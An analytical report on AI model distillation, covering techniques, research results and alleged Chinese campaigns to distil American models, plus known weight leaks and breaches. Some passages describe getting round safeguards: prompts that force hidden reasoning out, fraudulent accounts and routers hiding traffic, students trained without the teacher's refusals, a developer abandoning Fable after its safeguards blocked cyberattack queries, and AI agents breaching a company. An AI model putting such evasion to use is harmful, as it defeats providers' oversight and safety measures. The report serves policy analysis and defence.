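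The most common method is to have the teacher model write synthetic data, meaning new problems, solutions and worked tasks. Good text on the internet is finite, and specialists charge a lot to write more. A developer at the AI company Zyphra writes in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that his company also distils because models are vastly cheaper than people and provide much of the same quality. The distiller still has to decide what to ask. Lambert, who builds open models at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, writes in *How distillation is used today* that datasets for fine-tuning have contained around a million prompts, and that finding the prompts is now often the hardest part.

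A distiller can also extract the teacher's reasoning. Modern models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and a student trained on these steps learns how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. American developers mostly show only a summary of the chain, so distillers get around this with prompts that make the model output the full chain. The Frontier Model Forum describes a variant in which the distiller submits its own chains of reasoning and asks the teacher to criticise and improve them.

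In data cleaning, the teacher judges text from other sources. It can pick out duplicates and junk before pre-training, or find subtle errors in worked solutions before fine-tuning. Because sending trillions of tokens through a leading model would be far too expensive, a distiller can have it grade a small sample and then train a cheap classifier to apply the same standard to the rest. The student then learns from better material without imitating the teacher's writing.

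The teacher can also grade the student's work during reinforcement learning. This is useful for tasks that a simple program can't check, such as converting a large codebase to another language without breaking anything. CNAS treats this as a serious channel. Lambert doubts it, because model graders give unreliable rewards and the strongest models cost too much to use this way. The cost may not be prohibitive. Grading five million attempts of 100,000 tokens each would mean reading 500 billion tokens, which would cost $2.5 million at an assumed price of $5 per million tokens. A large developer could pay that, though it would struggle to hide so much traffic. Lambert's objection about unreliable rewards is harder to answer. He also thinks the known cases of Chinese developers using American models as graders involved too few samples to have a substantial effect.

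Imitation and reinforcement learning also work together. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen a successful attempt if there is one. If a model solves a problem with probability p and makes k attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is 1.6 per cent, so the model learns almost nothing from the problem. If imitating a teacher raises the chance per attempt to 10 per cent, the chance of at least one success rises to 81 per cent. The Zyphra developer therefore calls distilled data mostly a "cold start", and says the real leaps in capability come from the reinforcement learning that follows.

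### From copied style to copied reasoning

Early experiments made distillation from text look weak. In 2023 Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers (*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*). Human raters liked these models' answers about as much as ChatGPT's. But increasing the training data from 25 million to 150 million tokens hardly improved the 13-billion-parameter model's scores on tests of knowledge, programming and school mathematics. It had picked up ChatGPT's confident style without much of its ability. The researchers concluded that a developer would gain more from a better base model.

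Reasoning models changed the first half of that result. The clearest comparison comes from the paper that DeepSeek published with its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter base model. One copy learned by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps. The other learned by imitating about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek prepared mostly with R1. DeepSeek also trained smaller models on the same examples.

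| Model | AIME (contest mathematics) | MATH (competition problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32B student, imitation | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Same 32B base, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| 14B student, imitation | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7B student, imitation | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5B student, imitation | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

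Imitation beat reinforcement learning on all three tests, and by more than 25 points on the hardest mathematics. Epoch AI says the students had access to R1's full probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes fine-tuning on the written examples, which an outsider could also do with any teacher that shows its reasoning. The comparison favours imitation in one respect, because R1 had itself gone through a large programme of reinforcement learning and the student benefited from that training without repeating it. A follower that distils a leader's model benefits in the same way.

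Very small datasets can work too. In the s1 project of 2025, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues chose 1,000 questions from a pool of 59,000 and collected reasoning for them from one of Google's Gemini models. They fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5-32B on these examples, which took 26 minutes on 16 chips. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 27 to 50 per cent, and to 57 per cent when the researchers forced the model to think for longer. The test has 30 questions, so the first gain was seven more correct answers. Training on all 59,000 examples added one more. A thousand solutions can't teach a model much mathematics, so the student must have known most of it already and learned from Gemini how to use it.

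*The Distillation Game* (2026) repeats the exercise with newer commercial teachers and a much weaker student, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Before fine-tuning, the student solved 0.76 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems. Training on questions and answers alone raised this to 3.4 per cent, and adding the reasoning of a GPT, Claude or Gemini model raised it to between 52 and 55 per cent. The student probably started near zero because it didn't know how to present an answer, so the jump overstates how much mathematics it learned. On the harder MATH test, the student scored 11.3 per cent after training on questions and answers alone, and between 12.1 and 16.3 per cent when reasoning was added. The teachers' reasoning therefore helped the small student little on hard problems, which supports what the researchers concluded in 2023 about the base model.

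### What the student has to bring

How much capability the student gains depends largely on its base model. In DeepSeek's table, the 32B student reaches 91 per cent of R1's score on AIME and the 1.5B student reaches 36 per cent, although both trained on the same examples. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match it across a broad range of skills.

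*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) separates the effect of the student's size from that of the quality of its training. The teacher is a scaffold, a program that calls a model many times and combines the answers, and the student is a single model. The researchers varied the mix of data, the length of training and the number of trainable parameters, but a student with 1.7 billion parameters always performed worse than the teacher. Increasing the scaffold from 3 calls to as many as 85 improved the teacher almost every time but did not clearly help the student. A student with 4 billion parameters outperformed the teacher.

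This also explains why the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Lambert says that leading open projects have had trouble updating their methods to use the strongest models, and that a smaller, unexpected model often teaches better. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) compares teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters and finds that the effect of a large size gap varies by task. Most students improved, but on some tasks at least one ended up worse than before distillation.

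Distillation takes far less computing power than pre-training a strong base model. Epoch AI estimates that the R1 examples total about 4 billion tokens, while Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion. For a given model, the computing power needed for training grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so one pass over the R1 examples takes about 1/4,500 as much as the pre-training it builds on. A small developer can download a base model for free, but one that wants to come close to the frontier generally needs a better base than any it could download, and has to pay for it.

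It is uncertain how much computing power distillation saves overall. Epoch AI finds that models distilled from R1 match ordinary models' GPQA scores with several times less pre-training compute, and their MATH scores with at least hundreds of times less. This difference suggests that the savings depend heavily on the skill. Epoch's evidence for broader ability is rougher. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but its developers also used methods other than distillation. Epoch takes OpenAI's smaller GPT-5-mini to be distilled from GPT-5. Users preferred GPT-5 to it only 56 per cent of the time, though the mini models do worse at recalling facts. Epoch tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold compute disadvantage without closing it.

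*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge et al., 2025) used controlled experiments to examine why distillation in pre-training had produced better models for Google and others but worse ones for another group. The students in these experiments had access to the teacher's full probabilities. The paper found that distillation beats ordinary training if the teacher already exists, but only up to an amount of compute that grows with the size of the student. Past that point, ordinary training does as well or better. Ordinary training is also generally the better choice if a developer has to train a teacher just to produce one student. A follower that uses a rival's model benefits from having a teacher that someone else has already paid for.

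The gains are also uneven because a student learns mostly what the distiller thinks to ask about. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and concluded that distillation can preserve selected skills but can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. A distiller can also leave out safety training. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a student can keep strong coding skills while learning little or nothing of the teacher's refusals.

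Finally, the teacher's owner decides what a distiller can see. Lambert thinks answers without the reasoning behind them would be very hard to train on, and the school mathematics results in *The Distillation Game* support him. But the same study finds that student models still learn something from summaries of the reasoning, which many developers show. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and student models improved dramatically when trained on the reconstructions. A developer can prevent distillation by keeping a model entirely to itself, but hiding only the reasoning just makes distillation less efficient.

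### Whether a student can pass its teacher

Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares a distiller to a water-skier, who may at times move faster than the boat but never overtakes it. The article reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of the Chinese internet company ByteDance, told staff in July 2026 that the company would not use distillation to improve its models, because distillation would at best keep narrowing the gap and could hardly take them past the frontier. He accepted that ByteDance would fall behind in the meantime.

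On a single skill, a student isn't necessarily limited to its teacher's usual performance. A distiller can ask the teacher the same question many times and keep only the answers that pass a check. If a teacher solves a problem in 40 per cent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one of eight will be right. The student then trains on answers that are much better than those the teacher usually gives. It can also learn from several teachers with different strengths, or continue with reinforcement learning after distillation.

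These methods work best where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and code. Picking the best of eight essays on military strategy is much harder. Once the student is ahead of every available teacher, further progress has to come from its own attempts, which use its developer's chips. DeepSeek drew the same conclusion from its comparison in 2025, calling distillation economical and effective but saying that moving past the existing limits might still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. A follower could pass the leader in a few checkable skills this way, but to pass it in general, the follower would have to improve faster than the leader through its own work.

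### A shorter lag or a jump

The steps of distillation put a floor under the lag of a follower that relies on it. Suppose the leader holds a finished model back for h months before releasing it, and the distiller then needs d months to collect outputs, train on them and release the result. Even if the student copies the teacher perfectly, it is

h + d

months behind the leader's internal frontier when it comes out. ChinaTalk estimates that American developers' unreleased models add about two months to their lead, and Epoch AI uses three months as a round figure for a new training run. With these numbers the floor is five months, or about 6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index at 14 points a year. Imperfect copying would widen the gap, and the follower's own discoveries would narrow it.

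Distillers can shorten d. A team that only fine-tunes a model it already has may need a few weeks, and it can start collecting the teacher's outputs almost at once. CNAS reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its distillation traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. But filtering, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning still take time. Lambert thinks Claude Fable 5 probably came out too late to serve as a teacher for Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. A teacher also becomes less useful as other developers catch up with what made it special. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* makes this point about Claude's skill at using tools.

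A follower that distils each new public model can therefore keep its lag steady and smaller than its own chips and methods would support, advancing at the leader's rate for as long as the supply lasts. ChinaTalk argues that if a leader held every model back for an extra six months, the follower would get its teacher models six months later too, so the true gap between the two might hardly change. If the supply stopped, the lag would grow over months towards what the follower's own inputs could sustain.

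Theft has no such floor, because with stolen weights h and d both fall almost to zero. The thief also gets every skill in the model, including those nobody thought to ask about. Toner makes the same contrast, saying that distillation can speed up or replace parts of a developer's pipeline but cannot take a whole model.

Agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software over many steps on its own, is the hardest case for this distinction. ChinaTalk points out that a developer can hide a model's reasoning but not most of its actions, since the customer's own machine usually edits the files and runs the tests. A distiller can record those actions, train on them, and use the tests as a reward for reinforcement learning. Coding is also a large part of AI research and cyberattacks, so this skill alone could take a follower over a dangerous threshold. The s1 result shows that a strong base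 model can improve quickly when trained on the right examples. The follower might need only weeks, with no visible change in its stock of chips, and it could keep the finished model secret.

The change could look even more sudden in tasks where a single mistake means failure. The longest attack in AISI's tests has 32 steps. If a model has to get every step right, it completes 19 per cent of such attacks at 95 per cent reliability per step, and 52 per cent at 98 per cent reliability. A modest improvement from distillation could therefore turn a model that usually fails into one that succeeds about half the time.

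So distillation can produce a jump in a particular skill if the follower already has everything else the skill requires. The level the follower can reach this way depends mainly on the public model it copies, which the model's owner and outside institutes can test in advance. To go much further, the follower would need more reinforcement learning of its own, and so more chips. The results from *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* also suggest that imitation works less well on long tasks like these than on mathematics. Epoch AI notes that a leader can limit the danger by releasing its most capable models only to selected customers. If the leader has already released a model that can carry out such attacks, a distiller could copy much of that ability within weeks and run the copy without the owner's monitoring or refusals.

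## How much have Chinese developers gained from distilling American models?

American developers say they have caught Chinese companies collecting well over 100 million answers from their models. Nobody has published a measurement of how much those answers improved the Chinese models. Opinions on distillation's role range from a useful supplement to the core of Chinese AI development, and much of the disagreement is about how to infer the size of the gain from the number of answers.

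### What the American companies reported

Three companies made accusations of distillation in February 2026. In a memo to a House of Representatives committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work, as quoted in TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. According to Just Security, OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and had used third-party routers to hide where their requests came from. Google reported an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini models, according to Lawfare. CNAS adds that this campaign targeted the models' reasoning, and that Google did not name the companies behind such activity.

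The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which attributes over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic traced them through IP addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning and write out the reasoning behind finished answers. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while MiniMax was still training its model, so it saw the company switch to a new Claude model within a day of its release.

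According to SCSP, Anthropic in June attributed another 28.8 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba, who had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese developers and gives counts for five of them.

| Developer | Exchanges in the February and June disclosures | Exchanges in the September report |
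|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count |

The two columns can't simply be added, because Alibaba's periods overlap. DeepSeek's count for two weeks in July is eighty times the count Anthropic gave in February, though better detection may explain part of the rise.

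Exchange counts also overstate the amount of training data collected, because some exchanges had other uses. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, passed off the answers as their own and saved exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Alibaba also had Claude help build its training infrastructure. But the counts miss data bought from vendors. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and such purchases don't show up as the buyer's traffic.

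All these figures come from the providers. SCSP describes them as allegations that nobody has independently verified, and as lower bounds. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter because it competes with the accused companies and campaigns for export controls on chips. The Chinese government has called such accusations "groundless", according to The Insider's Russian-language news report *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Still, three competing companies described similar campaigns, and Anthropic says partners saw some of the same actors on their own platforms. Chinese developers probably collected answers on roughly this scale.

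### The agencies' case that distillation is the core

The strongest official statement came in September 2026, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and say the Chinese government probably knows about it.

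The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of Chinese developers' work. But a company can put great effort into something that only supplements its main work, so the inference needs evidence of what the distilled data did for particular models. According to the advisory's most detailed example, DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, the two models that made the company famous. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before at least eight of the twelve American models were publicly available.

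DeepSeek kept updating both models under the same names, and the agencies may have meant the later versions too. The table compares those versions with the listed teachers. It leaves out two small OpenAI models that the agencies call "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", because the names are too vague to match to release dates.

| DeepSeek version | Released | Listed teachers that had come out since the previous version |
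|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| R1 | January 2025 | None |
| V3-0324 | March 2025 | Claude 3.7 |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Grok 4 |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Claude Sonnet 4 came out six days before R1-0528, and GPT-5 two weeks before V3.1, so neither could have contributed much to the version that followed it. Both could have helped train V3.2. But Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025, after "mid-2025," when the agencies say this distillation ended. The list makes sense only if "R1 and V3" covers a year of updates and the dates in the advisory are wrong.

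On that reading, the list doesn't show that distillation produced the original R1's reasoning. Of the dated teachers, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available in time, and neither was a reasoning model. OpenAI's o1, the obvious model to copy reasoning from in late 2024, isn't on the list. The agencies may have unpublished evidence, and DeepSeek could have used GPT-4o's answers to train other skills. The list fits the 2025 updates better. Over that year, the gap widened from 3 points to 9 by SCSP's reading of Epoch's chart, though distillation may have kept it from widening more.

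The advisory has similar problems elsewhere. It lists Gemini 3 Pro as a teacher of MiniMax's M2, but MiniMax released M2 about three weeks before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so only a later update of M2 could have learned from it. It also lists GPT-oss-20b as one of Moonshot's teachers, but that model is open-weight, so Moonshot didn't need fake accounts to use it. These problems don't mean that the campaigns didn't happen, but they do suggest that the agencies listed the models each company had queried without checking which of them could have affected which product.

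The advisory also calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. But at an assumed $10 per million tokens, 6.4 billion tokens, one estimate of the size of R1's fine-tuning set, would cost only $64,000. The objection holds only if the cost of the data includes what the American developers spent building the teacher models.

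It is also unclear how independent the agencies' findings are of the companies' claims. Caixin Global's *In Depth* (2026), a Chinese press account, says OpenAI and Anthropic championed the investigation.

### What the volumes can show

CNAS also argues from the volume of data. It quotes Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges of February amount to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, and compares this with an estimate of 6.4 billion for R1's fine-tuning set, which it cites from Epoch AI. (Epoch's other estimate, about 4 billion, would not change the comparison much.) CNAS says the data would exceed R1's set "by orders of magnitude" even if divided among three companies.

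The companies collected very uneven shares of the tokens. Lambert's estimate works out to roughly 9,400 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. At that rate, MiniMax collected 19 to 51 times as many tokens as R1's set contains, Moonshot collected 5 to 13 times as many, and DeepSeek, with 150,000 exchanges, collected less than two thirds as many. An even division would have given each company 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times R1's set.

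At the same rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.4 to 3.8 trillion tokens. That is 8 to 21 per cent of the 18 trillion tokens Alibaba used to train Qwen2.5, and would be an enormous addition if it were all new, high-quality text, but much of it is probably repetition. When a model works on code over many steps, the software usually resends the whole conversation with each request, so a token count can include the same text dozens of times. Nobody outside Alibaba knows how much of the text was new, how much of that survived filtering, or how much went into a Qwen model.

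More data also brings smaller and smaller gains. In the s1 experiment, 1,000 carefully chosen examples improved a student model almost as much as 59,000 did. A company might therefore get most of the benefit from a small part of the data it collects, and blocking nine tenths of its requests might remove much less than nine tenths of the benefit.

CNAS replies that, whatever the exact volume, these are skilled companies in a fiercely competitive market, and distilling without benefit "would be a remarkable strategic error". This is persuasive, but it shows only that distillation is worth more than the small amount it costs. At the same assumed list price of $10 per million tokens, the February volume would have cost $1.5 million to $4 million, and many of the accounts were fraudulent or discounted. CNAS puts the cost of a large training run in the hundreds of millions of dollars. A company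 that spends that much on a model would pay a few million more for even a small improvement.

CNAS offers some other evidence of dependence. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, has said that Chinese companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". China also has few companies that sell expert-written training data or practice environments for reinforcement learning, which American developers buy in quantity, so Chinese developers may be getting the equivalent from American models. This is probably the best argument that distillation supplies something they would otherwise lack, though it applies mainly to post-training rather than to the base models.

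Anthropic is the provider with the best view of the gain. Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* reports that the company could not quantify the improvements precisely, but that Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, called them "meaningful" and "substantial." In September Anthropic wrote that its own research had found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it published no scores with that statement. Scores would be useful because Anthropic can train a student model on the kind of data the distillers took and measure the difference.

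### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

The most disputed case is Kimi K3, which Moonshot presented on 16 July 2026. Within days, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop it. According to The Insider, he described an internal platform that let Moonshot switch quickly between ways of accessing American models. The NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the accusation in September, writing that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3.

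K3's developer had little time to distill Fable 5. Anthropic published its safety documentation for Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before K3 appeared, and nobody could query the model for part of that time. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on 24 June that about two weeks earlier the Commerce Department had placed Fable 5 under export controls and Anthropic had shut off access for everyone. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and if its main training run took about three months, Epoch's round figure, the run began well before Fable 5 came out.

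Fable 5 could still have contributed to K3's post-training. Anthropic counted an average of about 250,000 exchanges a day between Moonshot and Claude from May to July. If Moonshot had directed all of them at Fable 5 for ten days, it would have collected 2.5 million exchanges, which at Lambert's rate is 4 to 10 times R1's fine-tuning set. Fine-tuning on that data might take days. The dates therefore rule out Fable 5 as the source of K3's general knowledge, but it could have contributed to late improvements in coding or tool use. Lambert's view that Fable 5 probably came too late seems right for most of what K3 can do.

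Anthropic's own report supports the accusation less than one would expect. Anthropic says that the vast majority of the customer requests Moonshot forwarded to Claude went to Opus, an older and weaker line of models than Fable. It mentions one distillation case involving its strongest class of models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is Zhipu's. Zhipu wanted Fable's cyberattack skills, but gave up when Anthropic's safeguards hindered it and switched to Opus 4.6 and another company's model. The agencies may know of Fable 5 data that Moonshot obtained in other ways, such as buying transcripts, but they have not said so.

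K3's scores can also be explained without distillation from Fable 5. K3 scored 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about four months behind Fable 5's 163, and distilling older public models could have brought it to that level. According to scaling01, K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, and Claude Opus 4.8 on 30. If Opus was the main teacher, K3's higher scores on most of these tests would have to come from reinforcement learning or other work by Moonshot, or from a favourable choice of tests.

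Many people found K3's own answers the most convincing evidence. Soon after the release, a screenshot circulated in which K3 called itself Claude. The Insider reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then analysed K3's answers statistically and found that it identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them. This suggests that K3 was trained on text from Claude, but doesn't show which Claude model produced the text. Some of these answers may also have come from Claude itself. Moonshot had not yet released K3's weights, so outsiders had to reach the model through Moonshot's servers, and Anthropic later accused Moonshot of secretly answering customers with Claude during those same months. Tests on the downloaded weights would avoid this problem.

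Other researchers doubted the whole accusation. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), in the South China Morning Post, reports that they pointed to the lack of evidence and that some credited the model's technical innovations. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of buying servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and of using more of them in Thailand, probably for training. If that is true, K3 owes some of its strength to Moonshot having more computing power than outsiders thought, and less to distillation.

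### Why outsiders can't separate the causes

To settle how much a model gained from distillation, someone could train it twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without, and compare the scores. CNAS explains that outsiders cannot do this because they lack the developer's base model, its private training data and the distilled data. The training runs would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and over $1 billion by 2027 on Epoch AI's projection. Even then, the result might apply only to that model and that way of using the teacher model.

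Analysts look for traces of distillation in what Chinese models are good at. These models come close to American ones on tests of science, mathematics and coding, but trail further on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI, which require a model to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Distillation would produce this pattern, because a developer can ask an American model for a million coding solutions but not for a general ability to handle new problems. CNAS points out that deliberate priorities would produce it too. A developer with few chips would use them for coding, which customers pay for, before puzzles. Tuning a model to well-known public benchmarks could have a similar effect.

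The same difficulty comes up with cyberattack skills, where AISI found a larger gap on long attacks through simulated networks than on short tasks. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, takes this as a sign that open-weight models can look strong and still generalise less well than closed ones. Distillation could be the reason, since imitation seems to work less well on long tasks, but so could a shortage of chips for the reinforcement learning that long tasks need.

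ByteDance abstains from distillation and admits to falling behind, so comparing it with its competitors could suggest how much distillation helps. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) dates the ban to well before the American accusations. If ByteDance is behind because of the ban, distillation helps its competitors a good deal. However, ByteDance is only one company, and it differs from its competitors in other ways. It has large revenues from other products and can afford to offer a weaker model for a while. Its researchers may also benefit indirectly from distillation, because other Chinese developers publish their models and methods.

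A cut in the supply of data from American models could provide a better test. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's latest defences have reduced the data that distillers collect from Claude by 90 to 99 per cent, at least for now. If distillation is the core of Chinese development, Chinese models trained after the cut should fall noticeably behind. The gap did look wider in late November 2026, but tighter chip restrictions and a change to one index could also explain that. Distillers could also still use other American models or data they had already stored. As with the rest of the evidence, the result will be hard to interpret because several causes changed at once.

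### How large a share is plausible

The most direct estimate comes from Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, who thinks the capability gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times. The article puts the current gap at three to six months and does not explain his method. His estimate agrees with the 13-month lag that 80,000 Hours cites for computing power alone, but this is weaker support than it seems because the 13-month figure depends on an estimate of China's chips. If Chinese companies have smuggled or rented more chips than analysts know about, the lag in computing power is shorter, and distillation accounts for less of the difference between that lag and the current gap.

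If Khan is right and distillation makes the gap six months instead of twelve, then at 14 points a year it adds 7 points to the best Chinese score on the Epoch index. That score rose 19 points, from about 139 with R1 in January 2025 to 158 with Kimi K3 in July 2026, so distillation would account for a little over a third of the gain. If the gap is eight months instead of sixteen, the share is about half. Both figures assume that distillation contributed nothing to the score of 139, and both treat "almost double" as a full doubling.

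A factor can therefore halve the gap while accounting for less than half of the progress. Much of the public dispute confuses these two quantities. By using the word "core", the agencies suggest that Chinese models would be nowhere near the frontier without American outputs, but they have published nothing that supports this. Toner told the Senate in April 2026 that distillation was unlikely to be the sole or even the primary reason why Chinese developers follow so closely. She considers several other factors at least as important, including real innovation by Chinese scientists and other forms of theft. Anthropic has since published much larger counts for the summer, which make it more likely that distillation contributed substantially but don't show that it was the primary reason.

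Although SCSP wants stronger action against distillation, it says that the narrowing of the gap does not show what caused it to narrow. It also says that Chinese engineers have made real gains, and that benchmark scores can't separate those gains from the effects of distillation.

Chinese officials reject both the facts of the accusation and its framing. When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July 2026, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments, according to The Straits Times. A commentary from Fudan University describes the campaign against distillation as a new round of technology controls and a sign of American unease about China's open models. Distillation is a standard technique, and The Straits Times reports that Beijing openly encourages it to make AI cheaper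 for manufacturers. Most of that work produces small models for narrow jobs and has little effect on the gap between the best American and Chinese models. The Chinese defence doesn't address the use of fake accounts and stolen payment details, or how much the companies that used them gained.

Distillation has probably shortened the leading Chinese developers' lag by some months. Three to six months is a reasonable estimate, but it comes mostly from one expert's judgement and from the lag being shorter than expected given the developers' computing power. Smuggled chips, better engineering and stolen methods could account for part of that difference.

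## Would anyone know that weights had been stolen or a model distilled?

By late November 2026 nobody had publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights. The known cases involve weaker models, or secrets other than weights. Perhaps no thief has succeeded, or one has and kept quiet. Distillation is easier to notice, because somebody has to send requests to a machine running the teacher model.

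### The known thefts and leaks

The public knows about a few leaks of weights because someone posted the files. In February 2023 Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later a download link appeared on the forum 4chan. In January 2024 an unreleased model from the French developer Mistral appeared on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. In October 2022 someone broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a company that sells AI-generated stories and images, and took its image model. None of these was the strongest language model of its time.

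Thefts took much longer to surface when the thief kept the material. In early 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about GPT-4, according to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express. OpenAI says the intruder reached only channels open to the whole company. The public learned of the break-in from the New York Times in July 2024.

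Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, while secretly working for two Chinese companies. The files covered Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them. According to the 2024 indictment, Google first noticed a new upload in December 2023 and found the earlier ones, some more than a year old, only when it searched its old network records. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, reports that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge so that he appeared to be at work while he was in China. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026. Toner says Ding was the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act.

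Toner also describes a spring 2026 breach at Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. Hackers took four terabytes of data, roughly the size she gives for a leading model's weights. Mercor's defences were probably weaker than those around a frontier model, but the breach shows that a thief can get that much data out of a company in this industry.

Three more cases came to light between July and October 2026. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) describes how three researchers from the security company Hacktron AI got into OpenAI's internal code repository in under 72 hours, starting with a malicious image on a public forum. They spent less than $3,000 on AI use. OpenAI says the repository doesn't contain model weights. In October prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room. Later that month Cathedral,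 a security start-up, announced that it had broken into Anthropic. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's AI agents found a way in within 12 hours, after its staff had tried for a few days and failed. Anthropic says the agents reached sales, personnel and IT systems but no source code or weights.

| Case | What the intruder or leaker took | How the public found out | Time from first act to publication |
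|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights | Someone posted the file | About a week after Meta's release |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Details about GPT-4 | Newspaper report | More than a year |
| Ding at Google | Chip and software secrets | Arrest in March 2024 | 22 months |
| Hacktron at OpenAI, 2026 | Access to internal code | The intruders reported it | Months at most |
| Cathedral at Anthropic, 2026 | Business records, staff messages | The intruders reported it | Not published |

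A state that stole weights for its own use would not post them online or claim a reward for reporting the flaw. The public would probably learn of the theft only through an arrest or a leak to the press, and in the two cases where that happened, it took over a year.

### What an empty record shows

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI in letters dated 30 September 2026. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their weights, and for an account of their defences. Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story in French translation, writes that few cases of stolen weights are known. The companies did not immediately comment, and no reply appears to have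 become public since. A full answer would reveal failed attempts, which might show how hard states are trying, but it would leave out any theft that the company had missed.

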